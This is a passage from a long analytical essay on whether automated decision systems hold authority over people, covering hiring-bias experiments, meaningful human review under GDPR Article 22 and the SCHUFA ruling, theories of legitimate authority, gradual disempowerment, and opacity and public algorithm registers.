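In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people in the US screened candidates for 16 jobs. For each job they saw five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. These four were equally qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers excluded any trial in which a participant picked him, because that participant probably wasn't paying attention.

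Because participants had to choose three people, they would normally pick either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse. They did this first without any advice and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had in fact set the recommendations, in some cases copying the degree of bias they had measured in real language models. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer:

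| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices nearly matched its recommendations. They resisted severe bias only slightly. The recommendations often influenced even participants who called them poor or unimportant, and hiring experience made no clear difference.

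This experiment is strong evidence that a recommendation can determine a choice that a person believes is their own, but its design made people easy to influence. Since the four main candidates were equally good, following the AI never meant choosing a worse person, and the bias was visible only across many decisions. Someone with no reason to prefer one candidate may sensibly use a recommendation to break the tie. A recruiter who sees an excellent candidate marked "low" might react differently, which the experiment didn't test. The participants were also paid volunteers who would never have to work with the people they chose.

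Recruiters often face many similar candidates and have little time, so ties are probably common. Human review is least likely to remove a bias when candidates are tied, because each decision looks reasonable by itself.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" AI bias in hiring, and that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. The first conclusion is too general, because the experiment behind it used equally qualified candidates. It is also uncertain whether the suggested remedies work. A 2025 University of Washington press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, says that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. The paper reports this drop as a trend, and none of its direct comparisons between groups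 was statistically significant.

### When reviewers catch mistakes

Green gives a counterexample in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to score reports of possible child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports to investigate. When the software showed incorrect scores, the staff overrode many of them.

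The staff in Allegheny could compare the score with what the caller had alleged. The participants in the Washington experiment had only the CVs, which gave them no reason to choose one candidate over another. A reviewer is more likely to notice a mistake if they have relevant information that the software lacks, or if the output plainly contradicts the file.

The bail studies fit this explanation fairly well, since the few judges who improved on the algorithm apparently had information that it lacked. Kentucky's judges show that people don't always defer to software, but ignoring it doesn't necessarily correct its mistakes.

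Task difficulty also matters. Wilson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people over-rely on AI less often when a task is easy, and that explanations help more when it is hard. This makes review processes harder to design, because organisations mostly buy these systems for decisions that are difficult or numerous.

A deployer can cheaply test its reviewers by slipping some cases with deliberately wrong outputs into their normal work and counting how many they catch, while making sure none of those outputs affects a real person. It could also have some reviewers record a decision before they see the system's output. If the reviewers catch almost none of the planted errors, the deployer should stop telling people that a human made the decision.

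### How the law separates advice from decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is a standard example. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

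Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to escape it, a company could comply by hiring someone to press a button. European regulators reject this reading in their guidance. They say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This covers the information and power tests, but the guidance sets no minimum time for review and no expected rate at which reviewers depart from the system's output.

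Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and only seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He would require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

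The evidence from Allegheny suggests that the first part of this argument is a little too pessimistic, but the proposal doesn't depend on that part. If oversight works in some offices and fails in others, an agency has more reason to test its own oversight.

#### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about her, since the bank had decided whether to lend.

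The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into or continue a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the bank could have told the applicant that its decision wasn't solely automated and that it didn't know how the score worked, while SCHUFA, which did know, could have said it had decided nothing. The ruling also matters for the separate right to information about the logic of a decision.

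This approach is based on the score's effect on the decision, even if a person signs off at the end. It also makes how often staff depart from the score legal evidence. If a lender's staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, it is hard to argue that they don't draw strongly on the score. If they refuse 60, the answer is less clear, and the Court gave no number. The refusal rate would also need to be compared with what staff would have done without the score, since they might have refused some of the same people anyway.

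The same reasoning could apply to vendors of hiring software in Europe. If an employer's recruiters followed a vendor's grades as closely as the participants in Washington followed the AI, an applicant could argue that the vendor had made the decision. Even if a score counted as a decision, it wouldn't automatically be illegal, because an exception might apply.

#### Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that a specialist team had reviewed the evidence. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic.

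The appeal court expected Uber to prove that its review was real, which makes sense because the company has the staff records and logs. A driver can't find out how many minutes someone spent on their file. If the driver had to prove that nobody had properly considered the case, a company could win by keeping poor records.

The court also applied Article 22 to some decisions less serious than dismissal, including Ola's use of a fraud probability score and of profiles that influenced which drivers it offered rides to. A single missed ride hardly matters, but a system that allocates work every few minutes can determine much of a driver's income. People could not make each allocation themselves, so sensible oversight would mean checking the system's overall results.

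### Changes to the rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 for people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the training and authority to overrule them. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

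That protection matters because a human reviewer who risks losing their job for reinstating too many drivers has only formal power to overrule the software. But the directive sets no minimum time per case, so much will depend on what national regulators and courts count as enough staff.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". This wording addresses token approval more clearly than the original, so it is harder to pass off an automated decision as a person's. But organisations also have less reason to do so, because the Act removes most of the general restriction on solely automated decisions, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. In place of that restriction, organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let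 them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's rule as well, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposal would replace that right with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's chambers of labour, describes this in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objects to the proposal.

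The proposal would keep the three exceptions, and its main change concerns the one for contracts. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a bank with a thousand loan officers has trouble arguing that it needs software to refuse an application. Under the proposal, it would no longer have to explain why the loan officers couldn't do it.

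The member states seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped them. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, in a recital, the explanatory part of an EU law.

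The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes changes on AI training, pseudonymised data and cookies, but mentions no changes to Article 22. This suggests the Council left the right largely intact, though governments could still agree to weaken it later. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position.

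The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027. The Parliament, Council and Commission can negotiate the final text only after that. The camps in the Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of articles on the proposal from the German news site netzpolitik.org. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

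Enforcement may matter as much as the wording of the rules. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, plans an enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. Regulators can ask for records that applicants can't easily get, such as logs of how long recruiters spent on each application and how often they overruled a grade.

### Open delegation in Utah

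A deployer can acknowledge that a person doesn't make every decision. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

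In the last stage, most patients will receive a prescription that no doctor has looked at. This is more automation than Cigna admitted to, but the state and the company have been more honest about it, because they have announced who checks what and when that changes. A patient who wants a doctor's judgement knows to go elsewhere. Cigna's patients received letters signed by a doctor, which implied that the doctor had considered their case.

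Openness doesn't make the AI safe, and the early stages are less reassuring than they might seem. If physicians find no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%, since a system with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 patients. If automation bias makes the physicians miss half the mistakes, the rate could be about 6%. If they find no mistakes among 500 patients, these rates drop to about 0.6% and 1.2%.

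Those risks may be acceptable for an acne cream, particularly for patients who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment, but they would not be for a drug with dangerous side effects. The stages Becker's describes also depend on how many patients the AI has treated. A stricter pilot would loosen supervision only if physicians rarely disagreed with the AI, and would have some of them write their own prescription before seeing the AI's choice.

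## Whether this influence amounts to authority

The second step of the overlord argument has to establish more than influence, because petrol prices also shape people's lives and nobody thinks they have authority over people. Distinguishing between influence, power, de facto authority and legitimate authority helps to test whether automated decision systems have authority over people.

Influence is any difference that something makes to what a person does, believes or gets. Power also requires an agent who could have acted otherwise, so rain has influence but not power. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a rough test: A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under someone else's effective control.

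De facto authority is power that has become a lasting arrangement. A mugger has power over a victim only briefly, whereas a housing office has de facto authority over its applicants because it decides case after case and everyone else treats its decisions as settled. Legitimate authority is de facto authority that its holder can justify to the people under it.

Lazar uses "authority" more narrowly, to mean the right to govern. When he says that a platform lacks authority and another critic says that it has too much, they may be making the same complaint. The second step of the overlord argument requires only de facto authority.

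### Five test cases

| System | What it can settle | Who holds most of the power | De facto authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Who drives first | Legislature and road agency | Yes |
| Navigation app | Nothing, if the driver can ignore it | App maker, over traffic as a whole | Usually not |
| Credit score | Whether someone gets a loan | Lender and credit agency | Yes, if lenders nearly always follow it |
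| Feed | Who sees a post | Platform | Yes, over authors' reach |
| Benefits flag | Anything from a phone call to a debt | Agency and legislature | Only if the flag changes payments by default |

Hardly anyone objects to traffic lights, even though they are fully automatic and drivers who ignore them can be fined. A legislature passed the rule, it is the same for everyone, and drivers can see the lights. A system is therefore not objectionable just because it is automated and demands strict obedience.

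A driver can switch off a navigation app. But if a delivery company docks drivers' pay for leaving the suggested route, it is using the same app to exercise authority over them. The app's maker may also have power over people who never installed it, such as the residents of a quiet street that the app recommends to thousands of drivers as a shortcut.

A credit score does not itself govern borrowers, just as a thermometer does not govern a child who is sent home from school because of its reading. But a credit agency chooses which facts count against a borrower, and the lender chooses the cut-off, whereas a thermometer's maker cannot decide that children who moved house last year have a higher temperature. The agency and the lender therefore govern borrowers if a low score nearly always means a refusal, as the German court found in the SCHUFA case.

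Feeds are harder to classify as authorities because they issue no orders. In *Lecture I* (2024), a version of which appeared in Philosophy and Public Affairs as *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), Lazar argues that authority doesn't require orders. Meta, for example, put a boundary around each avatar in its Horizons virtual world so that users cannot grope one another. Users have no rule to obey because the option is gone. Lazar then imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online society whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Its residents never disobey, and nobody threatens them, but they could still ask what gives the designers the right to choose. This is a good reason to count a feed's control over reach as de facto authority.

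### Who holds the power

Software that applies fixed rules fails Lazar's test because it cannot do otherwise, so the power belongs to whoever put it in place. Lazar thinks some newer systems pass. His main example is chatbots such as Claude. Anthropic, which developed Claude, trained it on a list of principles that overlapped, conflicted and had no order of priority. The model had to do most of the interpreting itself, so Lazar concludes that it and the company both exercise power over its users.

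Anthropic replaced that list in January 2026 with a document that explains its reasons and ranks its priorities, according to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. The model still has to interpret the document, much as a caseworker interprets a vague rule using power delegated by an agency that can correct or dismiss them. A company that can retrain or withdraw its model has similar control, even if it can't predict each answer. In any case, most of the systems in the overlord argument are rule tables, scorecards and ranking formulas, so people and organisations hold the power.

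A vendor can hold a surprising amount of power. Lazar gives the example of Northpointe, whose COMPAS tool scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many US jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts, but Northpointe's chief executive can do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Lazar measures power by its degree (how much it affects someone), its scope (how much of their life it covers) and its concentration (how many people it reaches). Automation often changes concentration the most, because a harsh caseworker can ruin only the families in their own caseload, while a vendor can affect people in every office that buys its product.

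*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, a 2002 paper by the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes a similar shift within government, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and judge their cases. In a screen-level one, officials type answers into a program that guides the decision. In a system-level one, the program decides routine cases, and the remaining staff mostly build it, maintain it and answer questions. Discretion, the freedom to choose how a rule applies, moves from the official at the counter to the people who turn the law into code.

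This account explains Colorado's benefits system well, because the programmers determined that some patients with breast cancer would be refused Medicaid, though they may never have met such a patient. It explains the Dutch childcare affair less well, because officials still made the ruinous decisions there.

A practical test of who holds power is whose decision would change the outcome for everyone in the same position. If moving the threshold would change it, the deployer usually holds the power. If the fault is in a formula that customers can't alter, the vendor does. If the software correctly applies a cruel statute, the legislature does. Several of them may share the power, but it still exists.

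### Why this power needs justifying

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), makes the best-known argument that rule by algorithm threatens legitimacy. "Algocracy" is his term, borrowed from the sociologist A. Aneesh, for a system of governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. He says explicitly that he doesn't mean computers seizing control. His argument has two premises:

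1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.

Danaher concludes that reliance on automated decision systems threatens legitimacy. He models his argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which holds that better answers do not by themselves give experts the right to rule, because other people must be able to assess the reasons. He illustrates the problem with an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is space. Everyone understands the purpose, but no worker could find anything without the software. He fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way.

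The first premise is demanding. Few people understand the tax code or helped to write it, and caseworkers rarely involve claimants much. Danaher doesn't expect people to know every technical detail, but he insists that they must be able to scrutinise the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose. He also grants that algorithms may be more accurate and less biased than officials, so refusing to use them has a moral downside. His argument covers public decisions, which leaves out lenders and most employers.

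*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of duties owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. The objection has some force against an imagined government run by software, but much less against a benefits agency, which has duties to claimants whatever tools it uses. Danaher considers whether designers hold the real power, and replies that this would only replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

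Under Philip Pettit's account in *Republicanism* (1997), some of this power would be wrong even if every decision were fair, because Pettit counts exposure to another's unchecked power as domination. A slave with a kind master may go for years without interference but is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. A ride-hailing driver in good standing is in a milder version of the same position if the company could close the driver's account tomorrow without having to justify the decision.

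How far an automated system dominates someone depends partly on that person's alternatives. A borrower who can choose among twenty lenders with different methods is less exposed to domination than one whose lenders all use the same score. Software can also reduce domination. A claimant who depends on a hostile caseworker's discretion may be freer under a fixed rule that nobody in the office can override, provided that the people who can rewrite the rule are also subject to checks.

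Lazar does not use Pettit's standard because he thinks removing the mere possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable. He asks instead about the risk of wrongful interference, and about equality and collective self-government. His criticism is fair if Pettit's standard is all or nothing, since most landlords and employers would then fail it. But the standard is still useful, if treated as a matter of degree, for comparing two systems that make equally accurate decisions.

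Lazar judges power by what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most smartphones. It protected privacy by keeping contact records decentralised, which meant that health agencies could not combine them with manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance, but he objects that two companies chose it for everyone when democratic governments should have made the choice.

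The test gives different results for different systems in the overlord argument. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, often decides sensibly and follows careful procedures, but Lazar says it has no right to govern because its position comes from Meta's decision to create it. Australia's benefits agency, by contrast, answered to an elected government, but it claimed money unlawfully through Robodebt. A lender that rejects an applicant in a competitive market is not governing in Lazar's sense, which means setting and enforcing the rules of a community, so he would hold it to a less exacting standard.

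### The case for following the machine

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most promising defence of such systems, though not with software in mind. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Getting the right answer must also matter more than deciding for oneself.

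These reasons include moral ones, so the theory isn't limited to self-interest. A taxpayer has a reason to pay a fair share, and a claimant has a reason to claim only what the law allows. If the rules consist of exceptions to exceptions, a correct program will apply them more reliably than a worried claimant or a tired official. On this view, a claimant who gets the right amount has no complaint merely because software calculated it. People also don't have to understand how the software works, just as a patient can sensibly follow a doctor's advice without studying pharmacology. This directly challenges Danaher's first premise.

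The defence depends on how well the system really works. Colorado's software fails immediately, since the error rate for food stamps rose after it went live. Good average performance isn't enough either, because Raz's test applies to each person separately. Suppose caseworkers decide 15% of claims wrongly, whoever the claimant is, and a program decides only 10% wrongly. Suppose also that the program is wrong about 40% of the claims from people with irregular work, who make up a tenth of claimants. Its error rate for everyone else is then about 6.7%, because

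$$0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 6.7\% \approx 10\%.$$

The program does better than caseworkers for 90% of claimants and much worse for the other 10%. The service conception could justify using it for the 90%, but an agency that cites the overall figure to justify using it for everyone has misunderstood the test.

Raz also holds that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Placani (2021) doubts whether this knowability requirement can be met even in ordinary cases, and it is certainly not met when an applicant doesn't know that a score exists. To meet Raz's conditions, a feed would also have to help readers act on their own reasons. One that ranks posts by predicted replies isn't designed to do this, and participants in Milli's study did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them.

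Raz's theory explains when someone should follow a directive. The most serious difficulty in applying it here is that the person who follows a system's output may not be the person it is used on. A driver follows a navigation app's directions, but it is the judge who follows a defendant's risk score. If the score is accurate, the theory gives the judge a good reason to rely on it, but that doesn't yet justify the judge's power over the defendant. One could reply that defendants, like everyone else, have reason to support a fair and accurate justice system. That may be so, but this reason supports the authority of the court, which needed a justification before the score existed.

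Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also separates performance from the right to rule. He uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean people's belief that whoever holds power over them exercises it rightfully. He notes that social media companies greatly expanded people's ability to publish but still faced a crisis over why a few firms should set the rules for speech. This account helps explain why people resist systems that work, but it is incomplete as a moral test because people can't reject a system they have never heard of. A secret score might cause no crisis, but that wouldn't make it justified.

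### When no single decision is serious

Lazar argues that a very small influence over each person can be a large power over the group. The power behind automated decisions could therefore be large even when their effects on each person are small. A rejected loan may be a minor setback, and a post that few people see is usually a trivial one.

Suppose ten million voters each choose between two parties by tossing a fair coin, and a platform's ranking raises everyone's chance of choosing party A from 50% to 50.1%. The effect on any one voter is undetectable, but party A's expected lead is 20,000 votes. Chance typically moves the lead by only about

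$$\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 3{,}200$$

votes, so party A almost always wins. Real voters don't toss coins, and real elections swing for many reasons at once, so a ranking this weak would seldom change the result. The feed experiments, moreover, did not find people switching parties. But they measured effects on attitudes much larger than a tenth of a percentage point.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that legitimacy can fail in the same cumulative way. People may be able to challenge each decision in a welfare system, while the decisions together disadvantage a group in a way that no official intended and that can't be seen in any single case. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims from one group and 12% from another. A reviewer who checks 100 valid claims from each group would expect to find ten errors in the first and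 twelve in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 100,000 valid claims from each group, the agency would wrongly refuse 2,000 more from the second, a difference too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

Appeals don't solve this problem, because a claimant who wins gets the money but the system still treats the next claimant as before. Engin and colleagues therefore want an institution that can see the whole pattern and has the power to correct it. They apply the same reasoning to content moderation and ranking, where millions of small decisions may narrow what a society can discuss.

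For individual decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible harm or difficult moral judgement, they go further and require a human to take part in deciding, however good the software becomes. They argue that only a person or a human institution can bear responsibility. This is less convincing than the argument about patterns. Cigna's doctors took part in denying claims, spending 1.2 seconds on each, and a government can be responsible for an automatic decision if the law makes it so. If software made fewer mistakes about whom to jail, insisting on a human decision would also cause some people to lose their freedom. Whichever side is right, patterns still need to be monitored, because a human who decides one case at a time can't see them either.

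### Whether institutions are still in charge

If deployers, vendors and legislatures hold the power, the word "overlord" seems misapplied to the systems themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) partly support this objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect advanced AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI's capabilities improve. They describe institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate species.

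This view weakens the claim that AI is literally an overlord. If AI changes an organisation only as fast as its managers, staff and procedures can adapt, the organisation still controls how it uses AI. The welfare cases fit this fairly well, since Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings, Australia ended Robodebt and Amsterdam gave up on Smart Check.

But the pace of change doesn't determine whether anyone's power is justified. An institution can do serious harm with twenty-year-old software, and slow change also delays corrections, as with Colorado's rule on cancer patients. Kapoor and colleagues' position is therefore compatible with the modest reading of the overlord argument, in which the rulers are ordinary organisations with automated tools, and their call for reform fits that reading.

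Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are less confident that institutions will keep serving people. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it can't neglect or mistreat them without limit. If AI does the work, that restraint weakens. The paper compares this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them.

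People could lose influence over how society runs even if no AI seeks power and every system does exactly what its operator asked. Companies that keep people closely involved could lose out to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People might still enjoy more wealth and better public services as they lose this influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment.

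This argument supports the idea of rule without a ruler. It also weakens the reassurance that deployers are in charge, since a manager who would go out of business by refusing to automate has less choice than their formal role implies. But it counts against the claim that such rule is "already here". It starts from the assumption that institutions still depend on people and forecasts what may happen when they stop, based mainly on historical analogies and reasoning about incentives. Today's credit scores and benefits flags are at most early steps towards what it describes.

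The welfare cases give mixed evidence about how much human staff protect people. In Colorado, eligibility workers entered fictitious data to get families past the software's errors, a kind of informal resistance that full automation would remove. In Australia, government lawyers warned early about Robodebt, but their warning did not stop it.

Whether an institution is still in charge depends largely on whether it could do the work without the automated system. Engin and colleagues warn that a decision made now can lock later generations into technology they never agreed to and can't easily reverse. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers might have to stop paying benefits if it switched off its software. Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check because it still had caseworkers to screen applications.

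## How the systems stay hidden, and what disclosure changes

The third step of the overlord argument is that people mostly cannot see the systems that have authority over them. This can happen for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. For example, publishing a program's source code doesn't help someone who doesn't know a program was involved.

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity. An organisation may keep its system secret, people may lack the training to read it, or a machine-learned model may combine so many facts in so many ways that even its builders can't readily interpret it. A more basic cause is that people may not know a system is in use.

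| Cause of opacity | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know a system is in use | Software that screens job applicants | Individual notice, public registers |
| Legal secrecy | A vendor's criminal risk formula | Disclosure laws, court orders |
| Lack of expertise | Rule tables for benefits | Plain summaries, experts who read the code for others |
| Nobody can readily interpret the model | A large model that blocks card payments | Tests of how it behaves, or a simpler model |

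Removing one obstacle to understanding a system often exposes another. A rejected job applicant who learns that an employer used screening software may find that the vendor keeps the model secret. If a court orders the vendor to hand over the model, it may receive a file of several million numbers that don't readily explain the rejection.

### What people know about these systems

In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them did not know that software chose which of their friends' posts they saw. Some had assumed that friends who never appeared in their feed were leaving them out. The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had selected. Many were upset at first, but most came to accept the selection. Months later, participants were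 about as satisfied with Facebook as before and used its controls more actively.

Forty people are too few to estimate how many users knew about ranking in 2015, and more people have probably heard of it since. But awareness of other systems is still patchy. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 61% of US adults had heard nothing about employers using AI in hiring. In *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that only 18% of people in the UK had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, while 93% had heard of driverless cars, even though far more people there have claimed a benefit than have ridden in a driverless car.

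These surveys asked about AI, so they may miss people who know that a computer handles their claim but wouldn't call it AI. They also measure general awareness, and someone can know that employers use screening software without knowing whether it rejected their own application.

### A secret formula in court

*State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, shows how secrecy can persist even when everyone involved knows about the system. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending, which rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

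Northpointe treated the way COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the tool's inputs, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It ruled that a COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings on reports containing the scores, including one that the vendor had not disclosed how it weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

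The right to check a system's inputs is of limited use when the weights are secret. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole and then found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. He could not show how much the mistake had mattered because he could not see how the answers were weighted.

The warnings are also a weak safeguard. A judge who reads them learns that nobody in the courtroom can check the tool, but may still consider it. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the Supreme Court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe permission to file a brief.

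In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, at roughly 65%. A court could therefore have used a formula that everyone in the courtroom could read, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### What public registers reveal

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems that government bodies use, and it mainly addresses the first cause of opacity. The UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes a two-tier template, with a plain summary for the public and more detail for experts. Early pilots produced six reports. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, and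 *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a total of 125 by April 2026.

Central government departments and their associated public bodies must now publish records. The government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. But that promise excluded the associated public bodies, and the requirement to publish doesn't apply to local councils.

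The Dutch register is much larger. On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organisations, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Amsterdam had published 69 and Rotterdam 28. Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined.

These totals are hard to judge without knowing how many systems exist. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation, a Dutch transparency group, put the register's coverage at only 2% after two years and called a complete register in 2025 unattainable (*Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes*, 2024). Even if coverage has tripled since then, it is only 6%. But the percentage depends heavily on what counts as an algorithm, and a missing fraud model matters more than a missing tool for sorting post.

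The Dutch tax office offers a more useful measure because it has counted its own systems. A 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, reported 84 algorithms classed as significantly affecting people. The office had covered 39 of them in 35 entries, grouping some together. The separate benefits office, which now handles the childcare allowance, would not finish publishing its entries until 2026, more than five years after the parliamentary inquiry into the childcare affair. The defence ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it was still taking inventory and would then have to work out what it could publish.

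A growing register doesn't show that anyone is treated better, and its usefulness depends largely on what the entries contain. If Australia had registered Robodebt as a tool that "compares tax and benefit records to identify overpayments", nobody would have learned much. If the entry had stated that the tool spread annual income evenly across fortnights, any welfare lawyer could have spotted the problem. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the research centre ADM+S, concludes that many are hard to find or uninformative.

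Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, which deals mainly with gig-economy platforms, proposes what a useful entry would contain. The entry would state whether the system advises or decides, where its data comes from and how much each input matters. It would also describe the training of the people who oversee the system and their authority to change its decisions. Outsiders could then test the claims in the entry.

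### The BOSCO ruling

Spanish software called BOSCO decides which households get the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable people. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag that the company must follow. An applicant who gets a red flag for not meeting the requirements is not told why.

The government made existing recipients register again by the end of 2018. About 1.5 million were then approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who qualified, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) by FSFE, a free-software charity. *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), by Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, gives figures of 1.1 million out of 5.5 million. Neither set of figures separates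 people whom BOSCO wrongly refused from people who never applied. Civio also blamed the complicated application process.

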